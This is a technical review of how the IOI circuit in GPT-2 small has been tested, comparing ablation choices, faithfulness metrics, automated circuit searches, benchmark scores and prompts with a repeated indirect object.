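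In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda give a reason to use a metric that ignores words other than the two names. They argue that a head that raises the logits of all names equally should not count as part of the IOI circuit, because it doesn't help the model choose between them. Using the probability of "Mary" as the metric would wrongly count such a head.

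Probability also has a serious weakness because it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda looked for important heads by running the model on an altered prompt and restoring one head's normal output at a time. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. To stand out from the other heads by their criterion, a harmful head had to lower the probability by 2.7 points, but negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by only 2.2. With ABC prompts, the original answer started at 0.05%, and probability missed both negative name movers. The logit difference detected both heads with either kind of altered prompt.

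KL divergence, which compares the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, avoids both problems. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable measure for finding circuits. But to score well on it, a circuit must also account for why the model expects a name, which Wang and colleagues did not set out to explain.

Chan has a broader objection to percentages, which he applies to circuit research in general. Suppose that random performance on a task is a loss of 10, the model's loss is 2.1, and an explanation achieves 2.6. The explanation has recovered

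$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} = 93.7\%$$

of the performance. Yet a loss of 2.6 might be typical of a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller, so the missing 6.3% could contain everything that distinguishes the larger model. The IOI score has a more meaningful zero point than random performance in this example, but the objection still applies to its missing 13%. If a much smaller model could reach the circuit's logit difference of 3.10, the circuit might leave out whatever makes GPT-2 small better at the task.

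### How the ablation changes the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers also choose an ablation method and a metric. They argue this using Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from a program instead of trained, so the correct algorithm is known in advance.

One of these models, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model uses only one MLP and one attention head. The disputed part of the circuit is the direct connection from the input to this head, and the head gets only each letter's position from it.

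Resample ablation replaces the information on this connection with information from another string. The letters' positions stay the same, so nothing relevant changes and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation also removes the position information, and the model fails without it, so the circuit has to include the connection.

The connection belongs in the circuit if working out the positions is part of the task, but not if the positions are taken as given. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* overlooked this difference. It tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling, but took the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and none of the three fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and used the resampling circuit as the correct answer, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

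The same reasoning applies to IOI. Any information an ablated head still supplies becomes part of the background, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

| Replacement value | What ablated heads still supply | What the circuit has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Establish that a name comes next, detect the repeat, choose the other name |
| Mean over ABC prompts | Sentence structure | Detect the repeat, choose the other name |
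| Mean over IOI prompts | Sentence structure and the presence of a repeat | Choose the other name |

Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for anyone who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for anyone who takes that behavior as given. The last row of the table corresponds to the Redwood team's early mistake.

The advice about zero ablation is less convincing for GPT-2 small than for a compiled model. In X-Proportion, zero ablation removes only the position, as far as relevant information goes. In a trained network, it also removes an average output that later components may rely on. If the model then stops predicting a name, the ablated heads may have helped decide that a name should come next, or removing their output may have disrupted the rest of the network.

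The argument also explains only part of the sensitivity. Zero ablation and mean ablation define different tasks because they preserve different information. But a mean over ABC prompts and an activation from one ABC prompt preserve the same constant information, so the task is the same, yet the scores differ. The score also depends on the number of prompts in the average and on whether averaging comes before or after dividing, though neither changes the task. These choices affect how well the test measures the circuit, so some are better than others.

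### Which choices the hypothesis settles

Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit by its edges should ablate edges, and that those who specify token positions should test at those positions. They see no clearly correct answer for most other choices. For the IOI circuit, though, the 2022 claims also determine some of these other choices.

The circuit includes both edges and positions, so the test should include both. Testing whether 26 heads are enough to complete most of the task means ablating everything outside them, whereas ablating the circuit itself would test whether the model needs it. Restoring activations in an altered run is a poor substitute for ablating everything outside the circuit, because the restored heads contain information from outside it. The choice of ABC prompts also follows from the task. If the replacement is supposed to be a mean, the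 only reason to estimate it from seven prompts is to save compute.

This leaves open the choice between mean and resample ablation and, to some extent, the choice of metric. It also points to a different test from the one that produced the 87%. The test that best fits the hypothesis is the edge test with a median well over 100%. That score is hardly a success for the circuit, because faithfulness in the 2022 sense is a distance from the model, which makes 130% as bad as 70%. A score above 100% suggests that the diagram omits connections that reduce the preference for Mary. Miller and colleagues think that such a score would have made the 2022 team much less confident and might have led it to include different edges.

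### Missing and misleading information

The choice between means and resampling depends on what an ablation is supposed to show. Redwood Research prefers resampling when the claim is that a component doesn't matter. If the claim is true, swapping in the component's activation from any other prompt should be harmless. Zero or an average may be a value that the component never produces, and the appendix on causal scrubbing describes two further problems with such constants:

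- The network's response to an unfamiliar value can shift the output in a way that happens to help or hurt. If inserting the mean makes a model's numerical estimates larger, it will improve the score on data where the model guesses too low and worsen it where the model guesses too high.
- A constant removes variation to which other components would normally respond.

Redwood Research illustrates the last point with a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but uses M3 when M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so M2 looks irrelevant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another prompt leaves M3 off, but M2 then sends the wrong information and performance falls. The backup heads on IOI make this a practical concern, although later work suggests that they respond gradually rather than switching on all at once.

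Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, take nearly the opposite view. They want to know how well the model could have performed without a component, and they distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion removes information the model needs. "Spoofing" inserts information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or that conflicts with what the other components carry. They count only deletion as evidence of a component's importance, and resampling also causes a lot of spoofing, as in the circuit for athletes.

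Their solution is to search for the least harmful constant. For a component A, it is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M_A(X,a)$ is the model's prediction on prompt X with A's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this prediction is from the normal one, $M(X)$. Li and Janson start with $a$ at A's average output and adjust it by gradient descent.

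By definition, no other constant does less damage. Random replacements drawn independently of the prompt can't do less damage on average either, because their average damage is an average over constants. Li and Janson therefore attribute any additional damage under zero, mean or ordinary resample ablation to spoofing.

On IOI prompts, they ablated each of GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs in six ways and compared the damage. The first column of figures shows the damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under each method, for the median component. The second shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, which keep the sentence but replace its names with three random ones.

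| Ablation | Optimal damage as a share | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample from IOI prompts | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Resample from the matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing its output with a mean over prompts with random names did about three times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance comes from the choice of replacement value rather than the loss of information.

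Resampling from matched prompts did far less damage than either mean, whereas Miller and colleagues found that resampling from ABC prompts lowered the circuit's score more than means did. However, one study measured the model's whole prediction and the other only the logit difference between two names. The means may also differ, because Li and Janson define theirs over all prompts together, while the 2022 team computed one per template. Neither resampling nor mean ablation can therefore be called stricter in general.

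The 2022 circuit does much better under optimal ablation than under the other methods. Li and Janson searched for circuits that reproduce the model's predictions more accurately than it does. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less error. Under the other methods, even circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less error. They conclude that the manual 2022 circuit is approximately optimal for its size, although 29% is a considerable margin.

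The manual circuit's good result on Li and Janson's metric isn't independent evidence for the circuit. They assume that the circuit captures the important components, because researchers built it with a detailed understanding of the model, and they take its good result as evidence for their metric.

Optimal ablation also has a weakness on this task. Li and Janson choose the constant that works best on IOI prompts, all of which repeat a name. A constant that encodes the presence of a repeat could therefore reduce the error and leave the circuit with less to detect. The constant could not encode where the repeated name first appeared, because that position varies between prompts. Optimal ablation may therefore be a good way to measure the information that differs between IOI prompts, but it is less suited to studying how the model detects that a name is repeated.

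Random noise is harder to defend because it can disrupt the behaviour being studied. Zhang and Nanda tested a version that adds noise to the embeddings of the words that matter, then restores individual components. On normal prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" instead left the name movers still working, but now favouring "John".

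The name swap and the noise also gave different results at later steps. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered 104% of the logit difference after the name swap but only 49% after the noise. Under noise, duplicate token head 0.10 seemed to harm performance, contrary to its role in the 2022 account. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the mechanism researchers are trying to observe, and they recommend replacing words with similar ones wherever possible.

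They also advise changing different words in turn. Replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every method they tried. The choice of word may therefore partly explain why a component seems to be missing.

### Standard measurements

Since 2025, researchers have been able to avoid some of these differences by using a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). One of its tracks compares methods for finding circuits. It measures each method over a range of circuit sizes, so the result does not depend on where researchers decide to stop adding components. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model, the two main scores are

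$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 adds more to CPR than one with a faithfulness of 1, but in CMD it counts as an error of 0.3, the same as a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.7.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help the model perform well and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including any parts that make the answer worse. The 2022 team included the negative name movers, so its aim was closer to explaining the full algorithm. An IOI circuit would score higher on CPR without those heads.

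The benchmark also makes the sizes of different kinds of circuit comparable, such as one of 26 heads and one of 1,041 edges. It counts including a head as including all of its outgoing edges, and including one of the head's output dimensions as including the corresponding fraction of those edges.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding harmful components. A method that ranks components by the size of their effect adds strong harmful ones early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness. On IOI, for example, a small circuit might contain both negative name movers before it contains enough helpful heads to outweigh them. This is a fair criticism of scores for small circuits. But leaving out harmful components improves the score only by making the circuit less like the model, which is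 a problem if the goal is to explain what the model does.

A common measurement at least makes results easier to reuse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its own method on the much larger Llama 3.1, averaged over three runs, and takes the figures for competing methods from the original benchmark paper. Comparing figures this way would make little sense across the seven studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed.

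Averages still cause problems even when the method is agreed on. CMD takes the absolute difference for each circuit, not for each prompt. If $f(C_k)$ is a ratio of averages, as it was in 2022, a circuit with logit differences of 8 and 0 on two prompts would get a perfect score even if the model's were 4 and 4.

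## Comparison with random and automatically found circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without a comparison. A score of 87% would mean little if random subgraphs did nearly as well as the 26 heads. And if a quite different subgraph did equally well, it would be odd to call the published one *the* circuit. Researchers have since compared the published circuit with random subgraphs and with circuits found by automated searches.

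### Three strict tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied the same statistical tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, a GPT-2 small circuit that completes a date range with a later year ("greater-than"), and two circuits from small transformers, one for Python variable names ("docstring") and one for repeated sequences ("induction"). For the IOI circuit, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues followed *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and replaced the activations along removed edges with activations from prompts with new names.

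Each strict test assumes that the circuit is ideal and fails it if the data contradict this.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's logit difference minus the model's on the same prompt, the assumption is $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}| < 0.1$, so the circuit should win on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be unrelated to those of the full model. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then shuffled one set many times to see how often chance alone would produce a stronger dependence.
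- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they "inflated" the circuit with a random path from input to output, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change in the score. They did this 10,000 times for IOI. An edge of the real circuit is unnecessary if its effect does not exceed at least 90% of these changes.

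The minimality test supplies the baseline that the 2022 version lacked, where a head passed if it changed the score by 1%.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Identical by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
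| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The published table marks passes with ticks, but its caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis. This must be the wrong way round, because the null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is ideal, and the text credits the induction circuit, which has two ticks, with passing two tests. The compiled circuits also get their tick for equivalence without a test, since they always tie with their models. (The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful, because the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal.)

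The IOI circuit failed all three tests, but the failures are not equally serious. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that was off by 3 in either direction equally often would pass. The result also depends on the ablation. In the edge test by Miller and colleagues, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit must have outscored the model on more than half of the prompts. In that set-up, it might fail equivalence because it outscores the model too often.

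The independence test gave p = 0.01, so the scores of the rest of the model are still related to the full model's scores to some extent. This could be true even if the rest of the model contains no part of the IOI mechanism. For example, GPT-2 small might give "Mary" a higher logit than some rarer name in almost any sentence, and that preference would show up with or without the circuit.

The minimality failure is clearer, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges, starting with the least important, with little effect on faithfulness. But the edge-level circuit connects whole classes of heads, and Wang and colleagues never made individual claims about many of its edges, so the result doesn't show that any of the 26 heads is unnecessary. Faithfulness also rose and fell as more edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues connect to components such as the negative name movers.

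Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a test with too little data will rarely reject its null hypothesis. The paper did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

### Random circuits

To pass the looser tests, the circuit only has to beat random ones. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits at each size by adding random paths from the input to the output. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model.

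This rules out luck, but the comparison is easier to pass than it sounds. If a random circuit included each of the model's edges with 90% probability, it would miss about 104 of the IOI circuit's 1,041 edges, and the chance that it contained them all would be about $10^{-48}$. This is only a rough guide, because edges added as whole paths are not independent. Large random circuits therefore almost always break the mechanism somewhere. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits only up to 30% of the model's size, although the induction circuit did better on the strict tests, so these percentages are a poor way to rank circuits from different models.

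Removing the IOI circuit also did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, whether the random edges came from the whole model or only from outside the IOI circuit. Oddly, removing the entire model, so that every activation came from the altered prompt, did less damage than removing the IOI circuit alone.

One possible reason is that a model run entirely on a prompt with three other names has no particular preference between Mary and John, while the parts left after removing the circuit may favour John, which is further from the original answer. The effect disappeared under zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

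### How automated searches work

Random circuits are a weak baseline. Search algorithms can look for a good subgraph directly, and the main methods differ in their criteria for keeping edges or components.

ACDC, the method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. It removes an edge, checks whether the score stays within a chosen tolerance, and restores the edge if it doesn't. This takes at least one run of the model for each of GPT-2 small's about 32,000 edges.

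Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of all the edges at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $x_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt, $x'_u$ is its output on an altered prompt, and the derivative measures how sensitive the score $\mathcal{L}$ is to small changes in the input of $v$. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes the score changes linearly between the two prompts.

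That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the score is the smaller of $x$ and 1, with $x = 2$ on the normal prompt and $x = 0$ on the altered one. The true effect of the change is 1, but the score is flat at $x = 2$, so its derivative there is 0 and EAP estimates no effect. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over several points between the two values. The derivative is 1 over half of this range and 0 over the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

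Other methods learn which parts to keep by gradient descent. When they do this for edges, the approach is usually called edge pruning. A recent method of this kind is IBCircuit, from Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*. It mixes each component's activation $h_i$ with random noise $\epsilon_i$:

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights $\lambda_i$ together, which should help with heads that can replace each other. One part of the objective keeps the noisy model's predictions close to the original ones, and the other rewards noise. The components with the highest weights after training form the circuit.

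IBCircuit is easier to apply to new tasks because it needs no altered prompts. But the noise it uses for each component has the same mean as that component's activations on the task's own prompts. On IOI, the search could therefore underestimate the importance of heads that detect repetition, much as the early version of the 2022 work did.

### What the searches find on IOI

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared six methods on GPT-2 small with their software library, CircuitKIT. They used each method to rank the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, then counted how many of 15 published IOI heads appeared in its top 15. They also measured how well a larger selection of components preserved the behaviour when they replaced all other components' activations, first with activations from altered prompts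 ("patching") and then with zeros ("ablation").

| Method | Published heads in top 15 | Patching score | Ablation score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that chooses the intermediate points adaptively. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model, without using gradients.

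A random choice of 15 components would include 1.4 of the published heads on average. The three EAP methods found far more, mostly name movers and S-inhibition heads, so automated searches support the later stages of the 2022 account. Their 15 components also included the first MLP, the only MLP whose removal alone seriously reduced performance in the 2022 experiments.

ACDC did barely better than chance. Its top 15 components included a whole row of heads in layer 10 and no MLPs. Seth and colleagues attribute this to their comparison method, which forced ACDC's variable set of edges into a fixed number of components. The result is therefore not good evidence against ACDC's search.

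CD-T looks like the best candidate for a rival circuit, because it scored well on both tests and its top 15 components, 12 of them MLPs, include none of the published heads. However, the faithfulness scores apply to CD-T's full selection. At the setting used, CircuitKIT keeps about 70% of a model's components, or roughly 109 of 156, so that selection may well include many of the published heads. By ranking MLPs first, CD-T may also simply be picking out parts that Wang and colleagues kept running but did not explain.

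IBCircuit's result is harder to reconcile with the original paper, in which it recovered the published IOI circuit better than ACDC and two other methods. Bian and colleagues ranked only attention heads and compared methods across many circuit sizes, whereas CircuitKIT selects 15 components from heads and MLPs together. The implementation may also differ. How well a method recovers the IOI circuit depends a good deal on how one measures recovery.

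Bian and colleagues also compared the circuits by performance. With few heads, IBCircuit preserved a higher logit difference than the other methods. Above 90 heads, its logit difference was around 4, lower than theirs. When they selected edges instead, IBCircuit consistently had a higher logit difference than ACDC and EAP as circuits became smaller, and its predictions were closer to the full model's. These results show that better subgraphs can be found for a given size and metric, but not that the extra performance comes from a mechanism missing from the 2022 circuit.

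A single method can select fairly similar components from different samples of prompts. In CircuitKIT, EAP-IG's selections from three samples of IOI prompts had an average overlap of 0.80 (shared components divided by components in at least one of the two selections), compared with about 0.54 for two random selections that each contain 70% of the components. EAP-IG's circuit also scored 2.1 times as high as random subgraphs of the same size. Much of the disagreement is therefore between methods, and more data would not necessarily remove it.

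### Whether there is a single correct circuit

Even a perfect search might not produce a unique answer. Suppose again that a model needs component S and either A or B. The circuits {S, A} and {S, B} are both perfectly faithful, and neither contains an unnecessary part, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit could return either.

The 2022 completeness criterion settles this case by requiring {S, A, B}, the only circuit that responds to every removal in the same way as the model. Under the 2022 form of minimality, A and B both count as necessary, since each matters once the other is removed. Shi and colleagues' minimality test would reject the same circuit, because removing either A or B alone changes nothing. The two minimality tests therefore give different results for redundant parts, and the IOI circuit, with its backup heads, has many of these.

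This makes it misleading to treat every alternative that scores well as a refutation. Two subgraphs may be fragments of one redundant mechanism, or may differ only in which weakly involved edges they include. To show that two circuits are real rivals, researchers would need to show that they describe different computations, but the comparisons of IOI searches above measure only overlap and performance.

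### How size grows with faithfulness

The correct circuit also depends on how much of the behaviour it should reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used EAP-IG to rank all 32,491 edges and recorded how many were needed to reach different levels of faithfulness on 200 IOI prompts.

The models were copies of the released GPT-2 small that Elimadi trained further on a billion tokens of web text. The "standard" copy had ordinary training, while the others had adversarial training, which adds small changes to the token embeddings, chosen to make the model's predictions worse. All the copies still solved IOI more than 99% of the time.

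| Faithfulness | Edges in the standard model | Share of all edges | Edges in the main adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49% | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested only a few sizes, and these counts are the smallest tested sizes that reached each target. The standard model therefore needs more than 8,000 edges, and at most 16,000, to reach 95%. A second standard model, trained on different web text, reached 90% with 4,000 edges and 95% with 8,000.

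The standard model's curve flattens sharply after the first 1,000 edges, which reach 87%. The next 7,000 add only four percentage points. This fits Variengien's guess that many more paths matter. It also suggests that a compact circuit could stop near the published score because the remainder may have no short description.

The exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. EAP-IG only approximates each edge's effect, and a better search might find smaller circuits. The main adversarial model also reached 97% with 2,000 edges but fell back to 92% with 4,000, so counting the first size that meets the target makes it look better than it should. It is also unclear why the smallest circuits scored about −0.97. By Elimadi's formula, a circuit with almost no edges should score close to 0, because nearly all of its activations come from the altered prompt. Elimadi attributes the negative scores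 to harmful edges, but the value is the same with one, two or four edges. The scores would make more sense if the calculation had simply divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, because the altered prompts swap the two names and should reverse the sign of the logit difference. The percentages would then mean something different from what the paper's definition implies.

All four adversarial models that met Elimadi's criteria for robustness needed only 1,000 to 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. IOI itself therefore probably doesn't require the long tail of weak edges.

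### The published circuit as an answer key

Researchers often use the 2022 circuit to grade new methods for finding circuits. Bian and colleagues, for example, treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, in which a head selected by the method counts as correct if it is on the published list and as a false alarm otherwise.

Scoring a method against an incomplete list of heads can penalise it for correct findings. A search that found head 11.6, the extra backup head that Ahmad and colleagues identified, would lose points, while one that reproduced the list exactly, including its arbitrary cut-off for backup heads, would get full marks. The reference circuit also varies between studies. CircuitKIT uses 15 heads, other studies use 18 or 26, and some grade edges instead.

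Overlap is also a poor substitute for faithfulness. Elimadi cites earlier work on EAP-IG which found that a circuit can overlap strongly with a reference circuit and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. Overlap is most useful as a rough check that a method finds the well-established heads, such as the name movers.

A newer problem arises when the method being tested is itself a language model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments to find out what each head in a circuit does. They tested it on six published circuit analyses, including that of the IOI circuit, from which they took 18 heads and divided them into six classes. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than Claude did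 when it was given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any experiments. Claude listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads by layer and number, and gave their roles. The paper describes this recall as exact, but the answer it prints wrongly includes 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads. Head 1.4 is not in the circuit, and 2.2 is a previous token head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

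This memory was easy to miss because Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original terminology, though one explanation of head 9.9 in the one-step version used the phrase "name mover".

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was relying on memory by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed when few results were shuffled, but fell substantially when more than 70% were. If Claude had only been reciting the published answer, accuracy should have stayed high even with useless data. The stable scores with less shuffling are ambiguous, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or still been able to see the pattern. Either way, a high score on IOI is weak evidence that such an agent could explain an unfamiliar circuit.

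The team also used a measure that does not assume the classes published in 2022 are correct. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For every pair of the 18 heads, the team swapped the weights that control where a head attends and, separately, those that control what it writes. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it put interchangeable heads together. Random groupings of the IOI heads averaged −0.28, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and the published classes scored 0.21, which is modest but supports them. The test cannot detect a missing head because it only rearranges heads that were already on the list.

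## Prompts outside the original templates

Every prompt that Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit contains one name twice and another once. On such prompts, it is hard to distinguish the circuit, a set of attention heads and connections, from the algorithm it is said to implement, which drops every repeated name and outputs the remaining one.

On the original templates, other rules would give the same answers as dropping repeated names. Wang and colleagues introduce the task as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, and a model could also succeed by avoiding the most recent name. The three rules no longer all agree when "Mary" is repeated too, for example if "Mary had a good day" comes between the opening and the sentence in which John gives something away. Dropping repeated names then leaves no name to output, while the other two rules still give "Mary".

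### An extra sentence about Mary

The 2022 team built prompts of this kind to see whether they could predict the model's mistakes from their explanation. They inserted one of five short sentences, such as "Mary was tired", into their usual templates. For comparison, they inserted the same sentences about John, so that his name occurred three times and hers once.

| Inserted sentence | Logit difference | Mean probability of the indirect object | Prompts on which the model prefers the subject |
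|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| About the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| About the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating "Mary" lowers the logit difference far more than repeating "John", as expected if the model relies on detecting repeats. But the difference is still 1.23, which means odds of about 3.4 to 1 for Mary. It should be near zero if the model suppressed both repeated names equally, so something else must help the model choose.

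The authors acknowledged that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand what happens inside the model. For example, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis of the original prompts could not have revealed.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

The 2022 experiment tested only the full model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* also ran the published circuit, on 200 prompts of each of these types:

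- **Base:** ordinary IOI prompts
- **DoubleIO:** prompts with a second mention of the indirect object, such as "Mary was happy", between the opening clause and "John gave a drink to"
- **TripleIO:** prompts with two further mentions in the same place, such as "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench."

| | Base | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
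| Logit difference of the published circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Each extra "Mary" weakens the model's preference for Mary, but the circuit does about as well on TripleIO as on the original prompts. The circuit's odds for Mary on TripleIO are about 24 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 for the model. This is a very bad result by the 2022 definition of faithfulness, because the gap of 1.947 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's is larger than the model's logit difference itself.

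The paper also reports that the model predicts Mary over John about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. That figure seems to be the average logit difference converted into a probability, since a difference of 2.118 gives Mary 89% of the two names' combined probability. It is not a count of correct answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 23.4% error rate from 2022.

### How the knockout gives the answer away

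The circuit does so well because of the way researchers test it. The paper calls the effect "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject. It works as follows:

1. The published circuit contains the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". On the original prompts, paths from other words through these heads had little effect, so the 2022 team left them out.
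2. On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model also runs these heads at the second "Mary", where they can signal that her name is a repeat.
3. The faithfulness test mean-ablates every head output outside the circuit. This removes the signal about Mary and keeps the one about John.
4. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal about only one repeated name. They attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from him.
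5. The name movers copy "Mary".

S2 is by definition a mention of the wrong answer, so by specifying that certain heads work only there, the researchers determine in advance which repeated name the circuit should suppress. This makes no difference on the original prompts, where only one name is repeated. On DoubleIO prompts, where both are repeated, the model has to identify the name to suppress without this specification, and it often does this poorly.

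The attention patterns support this explanation. Each head's attention to the word that helps suppress John was compared with its attention to the corresponding word for Mary.

| Head | In the full model | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (duplicate token) | About equal | Favours suppressing John |
| 5.5, 5.9 (induction) | About equal | Favour suppressing John |
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | About equal | Favours the second "John" by more than 2 to 1 |
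| 7.3, 7.9 (S-inhibition) | Strongly favour the second "John" | Favour it even more |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | Favours the second "John" | Much the same |
| 5.8 (induction) | Favours the word for Mary | Still favours it |

Heads 7.3 and 7.9 help explain why GPT-2 small usually gets DoubleIO prompts right. Even in the intact model, they attend mostly to the second "John", although both names are repeated. Either of the other two rules would fit this behaviour, because John is both the subject of the last clause and the most recent name.

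The paper traces the start of the effect to head 3.0, partly because heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend in nearly the same way in the circuit and the full model. But those two heads are in layer 0, with no earlier heads to ablate, so their attention could not have changed. The knockout still replaces their output at the second "Mary", and the loss may well begin there.

### Restoring the missing connections

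To find out how the model solves the new prompts, the authors started with the published circuit and restored paths from other words. Paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model on DoubleIO. Paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and paths from the remaining words made the match worse. The new DoubleIO circuit therefore has the ten extra edges already mentioned, and the TripleIO circuit has another ten for the third "Mary".

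| | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|
| Edges (110 in the published circuit) | 120 | 130 |
| Edge overlap with the published circuit | 92% | 85% |
| Logit difference of the new circuit | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Reported faithfulness of the new circuit | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Published circuit's distance from the model | 0.604 | 1.947 |
| New circuit's distance from the model | 0.497 | 0.253 |

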